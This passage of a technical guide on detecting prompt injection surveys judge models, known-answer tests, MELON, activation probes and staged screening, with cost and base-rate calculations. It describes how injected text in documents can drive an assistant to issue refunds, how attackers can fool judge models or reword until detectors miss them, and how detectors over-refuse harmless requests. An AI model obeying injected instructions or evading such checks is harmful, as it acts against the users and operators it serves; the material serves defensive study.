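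This type of detector needs a full model query for each check. PromptArmor, one such detector, took 1.04 seconds per input in tests by Zou and colleagues, almost ninety times as long as the small classifiers. It raised false alarms on 1.3% of ordinary inputs and caught 54% of attacks on average, but its detection rate ranged from 7% to 88% across test sets.

Results also vary with the choice of model and question. When Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, a plain yes-or-no question, it flagged between 89% and 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of task. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much larger model, and got no false alarms on 97 ordinary tasks. However, agents completed the user's task in about 21% of the attacked runs. They could do this only if GPT-4o had let the injected text through, so it missed at least that share of the attacks.

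A judge is also a language model, so instructions in the suspect text can affect its answer, just as they can affect the model it protects. An attacker could tell the judge that someone has already approved the message, or give it a different task. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, the Mistral judge missed every injection that asked for a hate-speech classification. It may have done the classification and reported that result instead of checking for an injection, though the miss rate alone doesn't prove this.

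The operator can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools and accepting only "yes" or "no" as output. An attacker who takes over the judge can then make it give the wrong answer but can't make it issue a refund.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test makes use of this weakness. The software invents a random string and asks a model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. It then adds the suspect text and checks the output for the string. If the string is missing, the model has probably followed something in the text instead, and the software flags the input. In symbols, the test flags a text x when

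k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where k is the secret string, g the detection model, s the instruction to repeat the string, and ‖ means that the software joins two texts. Because the software picks the string at random, an attacker can't write it into his own text in advance.

A test that checks whether a model can still repeat a secret string after reading the input can miss an injection, because a good model may ignore the injection and repeat the string. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary input. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The test reached 0.980 on Gemma2-2B, a small model that injections easily divert, but 0.500 on three models of the Qwen3 family, which repeated the secret whether or not the text contained an injection.

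In *DataSentinel*, Liu and colleagues therefore train a detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. The model has no other job, so its obedience does no harm. Training is a contest between the detection model and a simulated attacker, who wants the detection model to repeat the secret and the main model to carry out the injected task. The detection model should lose the secret when it reads the attacker's text and repeat it when it reads clean text. The full objective is

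min over g of { average of max over x′ of [ −ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(r ‖ x′)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) }

Here x is a clean text and x′ is a version of it with an injection. The main model is f, r is the instruction for its ordinary task, and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the stated target, and α and β set the weight of each aim. The first average is over pairs of an ordinary and an injected task, and the second is over clean texts.

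The inner "max" represents the attacker's choice of hostile text. Both losses inside the square brackets have a minus sign, so the attacker does best by making them small, so that g repeats the secret and f produces y. The outer "min" adjusts g to raise the loss on the secret for hostile text and lower it for clean text. This minimax problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternate between searching for better hostile text and updating the detection model. They found three rounds sufficient.

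They tested the detector on 700 clean texts and 35,700 with injections, covering seven types of task and nine existing attacks. Its false alarm rate was at most 1% for any type of task, and it missed at most 7% of the injections from any attack. The untrained test had a false alarm rate of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of the injections from an attack that uses automatically optimised text. Training took about three hours and cost $0.90 in rented computing. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 seconds with a smaller detection model that performed about as well.

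Those test texts were mostly short. DataSentinel's false alarm rate was at most 1% on four collections of short texts, but 100% when Zou and colleagues tried it on two collections of long documents. A retailer that used it to screen warranties might have to reject most of them.

Known-answer tests work well against injections that introduce a new task, but less well against hostile text that changes how the model performs its existing task. For example, a false statement in the seller's warranty that the guarantee excludes cracks contains no instruction to distract the detection model. The test should also be limited to outside content, because a customer's own message is supposed to contain a task.

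### Running the task twice

Zhu and colleagues observe that an agent's next action normally depends on the user's request, but after a successful injection it depends mainly on the injected text. Their detector, MELON, therefore runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the two runs.

Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers her kettle, and the attached copy contains an instruction to refund somebody else's order. The assistant reads the warranty and requests that refund. The software then runs the assistant again, replacing the customer's question with a neutral request to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. If the assistant requests the same refund, the request can't have come from the customer, so the software raises an alarm before paying the refund. With a clean warranty, the second run should produce a summary and no tool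 request.

The comparison has to allow for small differences between requests. MELON describes each tool request in words, converts the description into a list of numbers, and computes the similarity of two lists by the angle between them. It raises an alarm when

sim(c, h) > 0.8

for any request c in the current step of the original run and any request h from the second run so far. It keeps the earlier requests because the second run has no user task to finish first and may reach the injected task sooner. It ignores the text of the replies, which can differ even when both runs carry out the same attack. When Zhu and colleagues compared replies as well, the success rate of one attack rose from about 1% to 17%.

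The main tests used AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task with an attack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out every step the attacker wanted. Averaged over four ways of phrasing the injection, the attack success rate with GPT-4o fell from 16.06% to 0.24%, and two other models also ended up below 1.3%. The false alarm rate was 9.28%, or nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, but a customer who asks the assistant to follow the return steps in a seller's letter might consider the alarm a mistake.

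MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. Running the extra calls alongside the original ones avoids most of the added delay but doesn't reduce the expense. MELON is best suited to detecting attacks that make an agent take an action. Of 66 attacks that got past it, 73% achieved their aim through the text of the reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. The seller's original trick, having the assistant describe cracks as normal wear, would get past MELON in the same way.

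The published paper also calls MELON a provable defence, on the basis of a version that runs many neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If the scores are independent and their expected value is on the correct side of the cut-off, the probability of an error is at most

exp(−2n·d²)

where n is the number of neutral requests and d is the distance from the expected score to the cut-off. With 100 requests and a distance of 0.2, this gives e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. But the guarantee depends on the expected score being on the correct side, which is the very thing an attacker would try to change. The seller's trick produces no suspicious tool request under any neutral request, so running a hundred of them wouldn't help.

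### Probes inside the model

As a language model reads, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer, or stage of processing. A probe classifies text from these numbers, which are called activations. In *PIShield*, Zou and colleagues use the list for the last token, h, because it draws on everything before it. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The product w · h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ turns their sum into a score p between 0 and 1. PIShield flags the text if p exceeds 0.5. Training sets w and b but leaves the language model unchanged.

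Half of the 20,000 training texts were clean, and Zou and colleagues made the other half by inserting ordinary instructions into clean passages. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and kept the one that did best on held-out examples. Probes did not work well at any layer of a version of the model that had not been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the probe detects something the model learned from that training.

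PIShield caught an average of 98.6% of attacks across eight collections and wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary inputs across six. It needs only one pass through the model and no generated text, so a check took 0.033 seconds. The operator needs access to the model's activations. If the main model belongs to an outside developer, as the retailer's does, a smaller open model can process the text and supply the activations instead.

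The probe detects instructions, so it works best on material that shouldn't contain any. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions in a document can cause false alarms. A kettle's manual, for example, consists largely of instructions addressed to people.

### Comparing results from different studies

Zou and colleagues also ran several other detectors on their test sets:

| Detector | Family | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per input |
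|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's detector | Small classifier | 24.1% | 10.1% | 0.012 |
| Prompt Guard | Small classifier | 91.3% | 40.3% | 0.012 |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 29.8% | 0.7% | 0.013 |
| PromptArmor | Judge | 54.1% | 1.3% | 1.044 |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer test | 89.6% | 33.6% | 0.753 |
| PIShield | Probe | 98.6% | 0.5% | 0.033 |

PIShield's developers chose the tests, so their ranking needs some caution. Other researchers got very different results for the same products. Qin and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.950 for Protect AI's detector, while the PIShield tests found a detection rate of 24.1%.

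Both figures can be right, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every attack scores 0.3 and every ordinary input scores 0.1, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 catches none of the attacks. The attacks also differed between the studies. Qin and colleagues found that Protect AI's detector did worse on summarisation and reading comprehension, where the texts are longer and an injection is easier to hide.

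Near-perfect results for probes should be treated with similar caution. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites two earlier studies which found that probes can take shortcuts. A probe may learn to recognise which dataset a text comes from, or rely on its length or the position of the injection. Such a probe scores well as long as the test data have the same quirks as the training data.

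### Two messages, three detectors

Suppose the retailer tries three detectors on two chat messages. One comes from a customer who asks the assistant to ignore her earlier email and send the replacement kettle to her office. The other comes from the man with the coat, who has presented his request as a polite note about a new refund policy and avoided every stock phrase. All the scores here are invented:

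| Detector | Alarm when score is | Kettle message | Coat message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 50 points or more | 60 points: flagged | 0 points: passed |
| Small classifier | above 0.5 | 0.12: passed | 0.91: flagged |
| Probe trained to find instructions | above 0.5 | 0.88: flagged | 0.93: flagged |

The rules misjudge both messages. They flag the customer's harmless request to ignore an email because it matches a pattern, and they miss the man's attack because his wording doesn't match any. The classifier judges both correctly, assuming its training data included attacks like his.

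Suppose the probe's total, w · h + b, is 2.0 for the kettle message and 2.6 for the coat message. The function σ turns these totals into 0.88 and 0.93, which are both high because both messages contain instructions. A cut-off of 0.9 would separate this pair, but only by luck, because the probe was not trained to recognise which instructions a customer is entitled to give. The retailer would do better to use the probe on attached files.

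### Is an injection present, or has it taken over?

An injection does not always affect the assistant. If the warranty contains a hidden instruction and the assistant ignores it, a detector of injections should still raise an alarm, but a detector of takeovers should not. The retailer might want to know about the seller whether or not the instruction worked. The customer only wants her claim handled, and a system that rejects the warranty turns her away even though the assistant would have handled the claim correctly.

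Qin and colleagues built BASIS to tell these cases apart. It reads attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes the current one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. For each head, BASIS adds up the weights on the developer's instructions, S_ins, and on the outside data, S_data, and computes

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a head gives 0.3 to the instructions and 0.1 to the data, its ratio is 0.75. If an injection draws the head towards the data and reverses the weights, the ratio drops to 0.25.

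BASIS then applies two linear probes to the list of ratios from all the heads:

p_present = σ(w₁ · ρ + b₁)

p_takeover = σ(w₂ · ρ + b₂)

The presence probe learns from clean and injected texts. The takeover probe learns only from injected texts, with labels that record whether the model followed the injection. BASIS rejects an input only if both scores exceed their cut-offs. In the model Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about ten heads for each task, while the takeover probe typically used 100 to 300. The two probes relied on mostly different heads.

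Detecting the presence of an attack was easy on these tests, with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. The results for failed attacks are more useful. Qin and colleagues ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B under each of six versions of the developer's instructions, while the model classified texts as positive or negative. None of the attacks succeeded under the two strongest versions, but detectors that look only for an attack's presence still rejected between 91% and 100% of the attacked inputs, while BASIS rejected at most 0.2%.

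With weaker instructions, BASIS rejected up to 12.4% of the inputs on which the attack had failed. In the worst case, 265 of the 500 attacks succeeded and BASIS missed 19 of them. An operator who wants to avoid refusing honest customers has to accept some risk of missing attacks.

Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI tested whether other detectors respond to the presence of an attack or to its takeover of the model. They adapted five methods that read a model's internal state and tried them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. For each model they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 ordinary inputs, each consisting of a task followed by outside content. An attack counted as successful only if the reply visibly carried out the injected request. A separate language model compared each reply with that request, and a further check settled unclear cases. In total, 800 attacks succeeded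 on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

They then scored successful and unsuccessful attacks separately against the same ordinary inputs. The table gives the AUROC for each group:

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
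| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens, a method that translates a model's internal state into words, were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, which is a weakness in a security product. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily represent a blatant injection as suspicious and therefore resist it, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace and does more damage.

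The other three methods were better at picking out attacks that succeeded. Attention Tracker scored highest on these. It measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to the outside content. The role probe, which follows the work on role confusion, measures how much the outside text resembles a system prompt inside the model. The exposure probe reads the model's state just before it replies. It was trained to detect whether an agent had read an injection, so it isn't a dedicated takeover detector, even though it scored better on successful attacks.

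Other work supports the distinction between detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 cases in which a probe correctly flagged an injection that an agent had read. In 47% of them, the agent noted the risk in its own text but still took an action that did not guard against it. Gupta and Tembey also report that, among attacks in BASIS, a score for whether an injection was present predicted success with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained on success reached 0.953.

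Gupta and Tembey's comparison covers two models of similar size and one prompt layout. Adapting the methods may have changed how well they work. Successful and unsuccessful attacks may also differ in wording, length or source, and a method could be responding to those differences. The success counts do not measure how often attacks work in practice, because the researchers had replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with stronger versions that succeeded.

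If a detector finds an injection in the warranty but no sign that it has taken over the assistant, the retailer can let the assistant keep helping the customer while staff investigate the seller. If there are signs of a takeover, the retailer's software should hold any refund the assistant has requested.

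## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Lowering a detector's cut-off catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary inputs. The scores of attacks and ordinary inputs overlap, so moving the cut-off can't reduce missed attacks and false alarms at once.

Suppose the retailer's assistant gets 100 attacks among its 1,000,000 messages a day, and the retailer tries four cut-offs on one detector. The rates are invented:

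| Cut-off | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks flagged | Ordinary messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 5% | 97 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.2% | 75 | 2,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.02% | 50 | 200 | 20% |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. At a cut-off of 0.5, more than 99 of every 100 alarms are false, so precision is below 1% even though the detector appears to perform well.

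### Why most alarms are false

Let π be the share of attacks in the traffic, t the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Of N messages, πN are attacks, and the detector flags πNt of them. The other (1 − π)N are ordinary, and it flags (1 − π)Nf of those. Dividing the flagged attacks by all flagged messages, N cancels out:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With π = 0.0001, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the share of alarms that are real is 90 / (90 + 9,999), or 0.9%. If a review takes two minutes, reviewing the day's 10,089 alarms takes 336 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 42 people.

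People who hear "90% detection, 1% false alarms" tend to commit the base-rate fallacy and expect most alarms to be real. The fallacy is to judge a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. His example was a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so π is 0.00002. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false alarm rate of 0.001% would give a precision of only 66%. At a detection rate of 70%, precision would still be 58%. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 2% even if every intrusion were detected.

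For the retailer, too, raising detection from 90% to 100% would lift precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would lift it to 8.3%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one ordinary message in 11,000.

A detector whose alarms are right half the time may not be good enough either. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he turned to research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most of them would have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. An abstract for *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

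### Measuring rare events

The retailer has to estimate π, which is hard. If staff read 10,000 messages at random, they will find one attack on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the day's total is also unreliable, because if the actual false alarm rate is 1.01% rather than 1%, there will be 100 extra false alarms, as many as there are attacks. Reviewing a random sample of the alarms is more informative. A sample of 1,000 should contain about nine attacks, which gives a rough, direct estimate of precision, but it won't include any attacks the detector missed.

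It takes a lot of data to show that a false alarm rate is very low. If a detector raises no false alarms on n ordinary messages, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. The GPT-4o judge that Zhu and colleagues tested raised none on 97 ordinary tasks, which is compatible with a rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the retailer would need about 30,000 ordinary messages with no false alarms.

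The messages used to set the threshold should also come from the company's own customers. Munirathinam mentions a classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.5% on test data that matched its training data, and argues that this rate can't be compared with results on unfamiliar text.

### Two detectors in a row

The retailer can also get better precision by using two detectors in sequence. A small classifier with a low cut-off checks every message, with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It sends whatever it flags to a slower judging model. Of the messages that reach it, the judge flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of the ordinary ones.

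| | Attacks | Ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 |
| Messages the classifier flags | 95 | 19,998 |
| Messages the judge also flags | 85.5 | 400 |

Precision is now 85.5 / 485.5, or 17.6%, and overall detection is 85.5%. Compared with the single detector at 0.5, the retailer catches four or five fewer attacks a day and has about 9,600 fewer alarms to review. The judge does so well because attacks make up 0.47% of the messages it receives, 47 times their share of all messages.

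Computing costs fall too. If the classifier costs c₁ per message, the judge costs c₂, and the classifier passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost per message is

c₁ + q·c₂

Suppose the judge costs 90 times as much per message as the classifier. If the classifier screens every message and passes 2% of them to the judge, the average cost per message is 1 + 0.02 × 90 = 2.8 times that of the classifier alone, compared with 90 times for judging every message.

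The example assumes that the judge's rates hold for the messages it receives, but a published false alarm rate is usually measured on ordinary traffic as a whole. The classifier has already wrongly flagged the 19,998 ordinary messages that reach the judge. Many will be odd, like the customer's request to ignore her earlier email, and the judge may wrongly flag them too. If it flags 20% of them, about 4,000 false alarms remain and precision drops to 2.1%. The retailer should therefore test the judge on messages that the classifier has flagged, and choose two detectors that make different mistakes.

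The example also assumes that the share of attacks is known and that attackers don't change their text in response to either detector. The five attacks that the classifier misses never reach the judge, so the classifier needs a low cut-off. This is practical because its false alarms use only a little computing.

### What a mistake costs

Precision doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. That depends on what the retailer loses from each kind of mistake.

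Let p be the probability that a particular message is an attack, given its score. Let M be the cost of missing an attack, B the cost of blocking an honest customer, and R the cost of a review. Letting the message through has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. A review costs R, provided the reviewer always decides correctly and the delay does no harm. Comparing these gives two cut-offs:

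review rather than let through when p > R / M

block rather than review when p > 1 − R / B

If reviews are too expensive to be worthwhile, the retailer should block when p > B / (B + M).

For a $200 refund request, a successful attack costs the retailer $200, wrongly blocking a customer costs perhaps $20 in goodwill and follow-up calls, and a review costs $2. The retailer should review the request if p, the probability that it is an attack, exceeds 1%, and block it without review only if p exceeds 90%.

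For a question about opening hours, the worst likely result is a silly answer that costs the retailer $0.50. Reviewing the question would cost more than the harm it prevents. If a wrongful block costs $5, the retailer should block only when p exceeds 91%, and in practice it can let nearly everything through.

This lenient cut-off is safe only if the assistant can't issue refunds in that conversation, so the retailer should base the threshold on what the assistant can do rather than on the message's apparent topic.

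A detector's score is usually not the same thing as p. Suppose a probe learned from a training set that was half attacks, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that set. For traffic in which attacks have a share π, the retailer can convert a score s with Bayes' rule:

p / (1 − p) = [π / (1 − π)] × [s / (1 − s)]

When one message in 10,000 is an attack, a score of 0.88 corresponds to a p of only 0.07%. A refund request is worth reviewing at a p of 1%, which would require a score of 0.99. But attackers who want money will concentrate on refunds. If 80 of the 100 daily attacks are among 20,000 refund requests, π for those requests is 0.4%, and a score of 0.72 is enough. The higher share of attacks and the greater loss both justify a lower cut-off for refunds.

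Many detectors' scores are not accurate probabilities for any traffic. With such a detector, the retailer can test several cut-offs and add up the losses at each. If each miss costs $200 and every alarm gets a $2 review, the four cut-offs in the opening table lead to daily losses of $100,784 at 0.3, $22,178 at 0.5, $9,150 at 0.7 and $10,500 at 0.9. Of these, 0.7 is best, but 0.5 would be best if each miss cost $2,000.

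### Harmless messages that look like attacks

Some false alarms have a systematic cause. Injections often contain words such as "ignore", so a classifier can learn to treat those words as signs of an attack. It then flags a programmer who asks whether she can ignore a warning in her code. Researchers call this over-defence. It matters a lot to retailers, whose customers often write "cancel" and "ignore my last message".

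*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test made up of 339 harmless prompts that contain trigger words, which are common in attacks and much less common in harmless prompts. To find these words, the researchers compared each word's frequency rank in collections of attacks and of harmless prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words. The model wrote harmless sentences around the remaining ones, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand. The prompts are in three equal groups, containing one, two or three trigger words each.

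Their results, with accuracy converted to rates of error and detection, show how differently the detectors behaved. The middle column covers harmless prompts from two other collections:

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (original version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Protect AI's detector | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
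| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard's detection rate of 97.1% means little because the model also flags nearly every harmless prompt that contains a trigger word. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, rarely raises a false alarm but misses most attacks.

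InjecGuard is the researchers' own detector, which they renamed PIGuard when they published the work (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). To reduce over-defence, they trained a classifier and gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless examples containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

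That is an improvement, but the same language model with the same prompt wrote both the NotInject sentences and the new training examples. PIGuard may therefore do worse on harmless text from other sources. The retailer would also get about 143,000 false alarms a day at PIGuard's false alarm rate of 14.3% on the other prompts.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested how much trigger words contribute to false alarms. They ran several detectors on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, then again with those words removed. The false alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% for Protect AI's detector and from 11.5% to 1.7% for Prompt Guard 2. The rate for a detector from the company Deepset barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%, so trigger words can't explain most of its errors.

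The same researchers found a related fault in language models trained to resist injections. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, one such model refused the second question 90% of the time, compared with 4% before the training. A customer who asks two questions in one message could also have the second one refused.

Reducing over-defence can leave a detector too lenient for one operator's traffic and still too strict for another's. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), PIGuard as released caught 24% of injections meant to take effect at once and 47% of injections that wait for a condition. After further training on examples from the same collection, it caught about 94% of both. But a developer who converted PIGuard to another software format advises users on the *PIGuard onnx* page to raise the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, because the default blocks too much harmless text.

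Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may not represent specialised fields. *CAPTURE* (2025) addresses this by placing NotInject's trigger words in harmless prompts from six subject areas, including films and shares. The retailer can do the same with its own messages about cancelled orders and overridden delivery addresses. It should report the false alarm rate on these separately, because a detector that wrongly flags every customer who writes "cancel" might still look acceptable in an average over a million messages.

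### Staged screening at Anthropic

The most detailed figures for staged detectors come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its detectors screen for dangerous content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are not designed to find injected instructions, but they have the same base-rate problem because almost all of their traffic is harmless.

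Anthropic introduced the approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's reply. Both were trained on artificial examples that a language model produced from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The system could also miss harmful exchanges, because a prompt and a reply can each look harmless when checked separately.

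They therefore tried an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This was harder to fool but took 50% more computing than their own version of the older design. Next they put a classifier about a third of its size in front of it. The small one read everything and passed on around 10%. They set its cut-off so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. To spare ordinary users, they set the larger one's cut-off so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chat conversations.

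The compute figures fit the formula given earlier. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, although much of that saving came from more efficient software rather than the staging.

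The final version begins with a probe that reads the protected model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. It scores the reply token by token, and because one alarm is enough to stop a reply, an isolated high score could block a harmless answer. A running average over recent tokens prevents this. When the average passes a cut-off, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

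final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a classifier helps because they make fairly different mistakes. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also caught more of these attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

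Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals by running the final version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured robustness by paying people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one strategy got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

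| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

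The new design saves a lot of computing because the probe passes on only 5.5% of traffic. If the older design still adds 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds about 0.8%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% suggests. Anthropic's later version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the system with a small and a large classifier refused less than the final one does.

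The evidence that the final version is more robust than its predecessor is weak. At the predecessor's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck.

These counts don't give a detection rate. The closest figure comes from a test of a similar probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. Around 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the reply was harmful and the probe never flagged it. The probe's cut-off again gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The attackers had not been trying to evade this probe, and someone who was might succeed more often.

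A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges, both justified and wrongful. If one exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons help, at most ten of those 500 refusals are correct, a precision of at most 2%. Anthropic can accept this because a missed attempt could be catastrophic, while most users who are wrongly refused only lose an answer.

### Staged screening at OpenAI

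Cunningham and colleagues explain that the fast first classifier in OpenAI's system looks for a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes the version for GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026. A topic classifier picks out conversations about biology or cyber security, and a model trained to reason about safety then judges them. A biology student's homework will often reach the reasoning model, but the great majority of conversations don't.

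OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that the two larger models in the family also have classifiers that read their activations and can interrupt an unsafe answer. The largest model's cyber security safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This is not a detection rate, because an operator can block ten times as much by lowering the cut-off, and it is unclear how much of the "potentially harmful" activity was an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Under the cost rule, the retry option reduces B, the cost of a wrongful block, which justifies a lower cut-off.

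OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a wider range of cyber security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because attacks make up a larger share of what such accounts send. OpenAI warns that its monitors may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cyber security. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the largest GPT-5.6 model, but these figures measure the models' own refusals. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for the monitors in the post.

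Like other filters for forbidden content, these systems would do little against the man with the coat, but the retailer can borrow their design. A simple rule can replace the topic classifier and check whether the assistant could issue a refund or change an order in the current conversation. If it could, a judging model reads the exchange. Otherwise, the system logs the small classifier's score and the assistant answers the customer's question about opening hours.

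## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

Every detection rate in the retailer's calculations comes from existing attacks, but the man with the coat can still change his attack. If the assistant rejects his note about a new refund policy, he can reword it and send it again, and he needs only one version to work.

Suppose a detector flags each version with probability t, whatever happened to the others. The chance that at least one of k versions gets past it is

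1 − tᵏ

With t = 0.9, this comes to 10% for one version and 88% for twenty. Even with t = 0.99, a hundred versions give him a 63% chance. In practice the attempts aren't independent. Twenty near-copies may all fail for the same reason, which helps the retailer, but an attacker who sees which versions fail can work out why and do better than he would by guessing.

### What a fixed list of attacks measures

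A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks, none of which were written in response to the defence being tested. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against agents, describes what such a set measures as robustness to a "frozen distribution" and notes that most reported attack success rates still come from static sets.

The lists also go out of date. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the listed attacks worked against earlier models, and that many developers build their defences from similar examples. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated agent tasks on which Zhu and colleagues tested MELON. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded, even without a detector, but an automated attacker that kept revising its text succeeded in 75% of scenarios. If the retailer had put a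 detector in front of this model and run only the standard attack, it would have measured an attack success rate of 0% even if the detector never flagged anything.

Researchers use "adaptive" in different senses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in machine learning it usually describes an attacker who knows the defence, while in security it describes one who refines an attack by interacting with the target repeatedly. The man with the coat knows nothing about the retailer's detector but sees every reply. The kettle's seller might know which detector the retailer bought, and he can also open an account, attach his own warranty and watch what happens. A test that gives the attacker only knowledge of the detector, or only repeated attempts, will underestimate him.

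### Setting up a sound test

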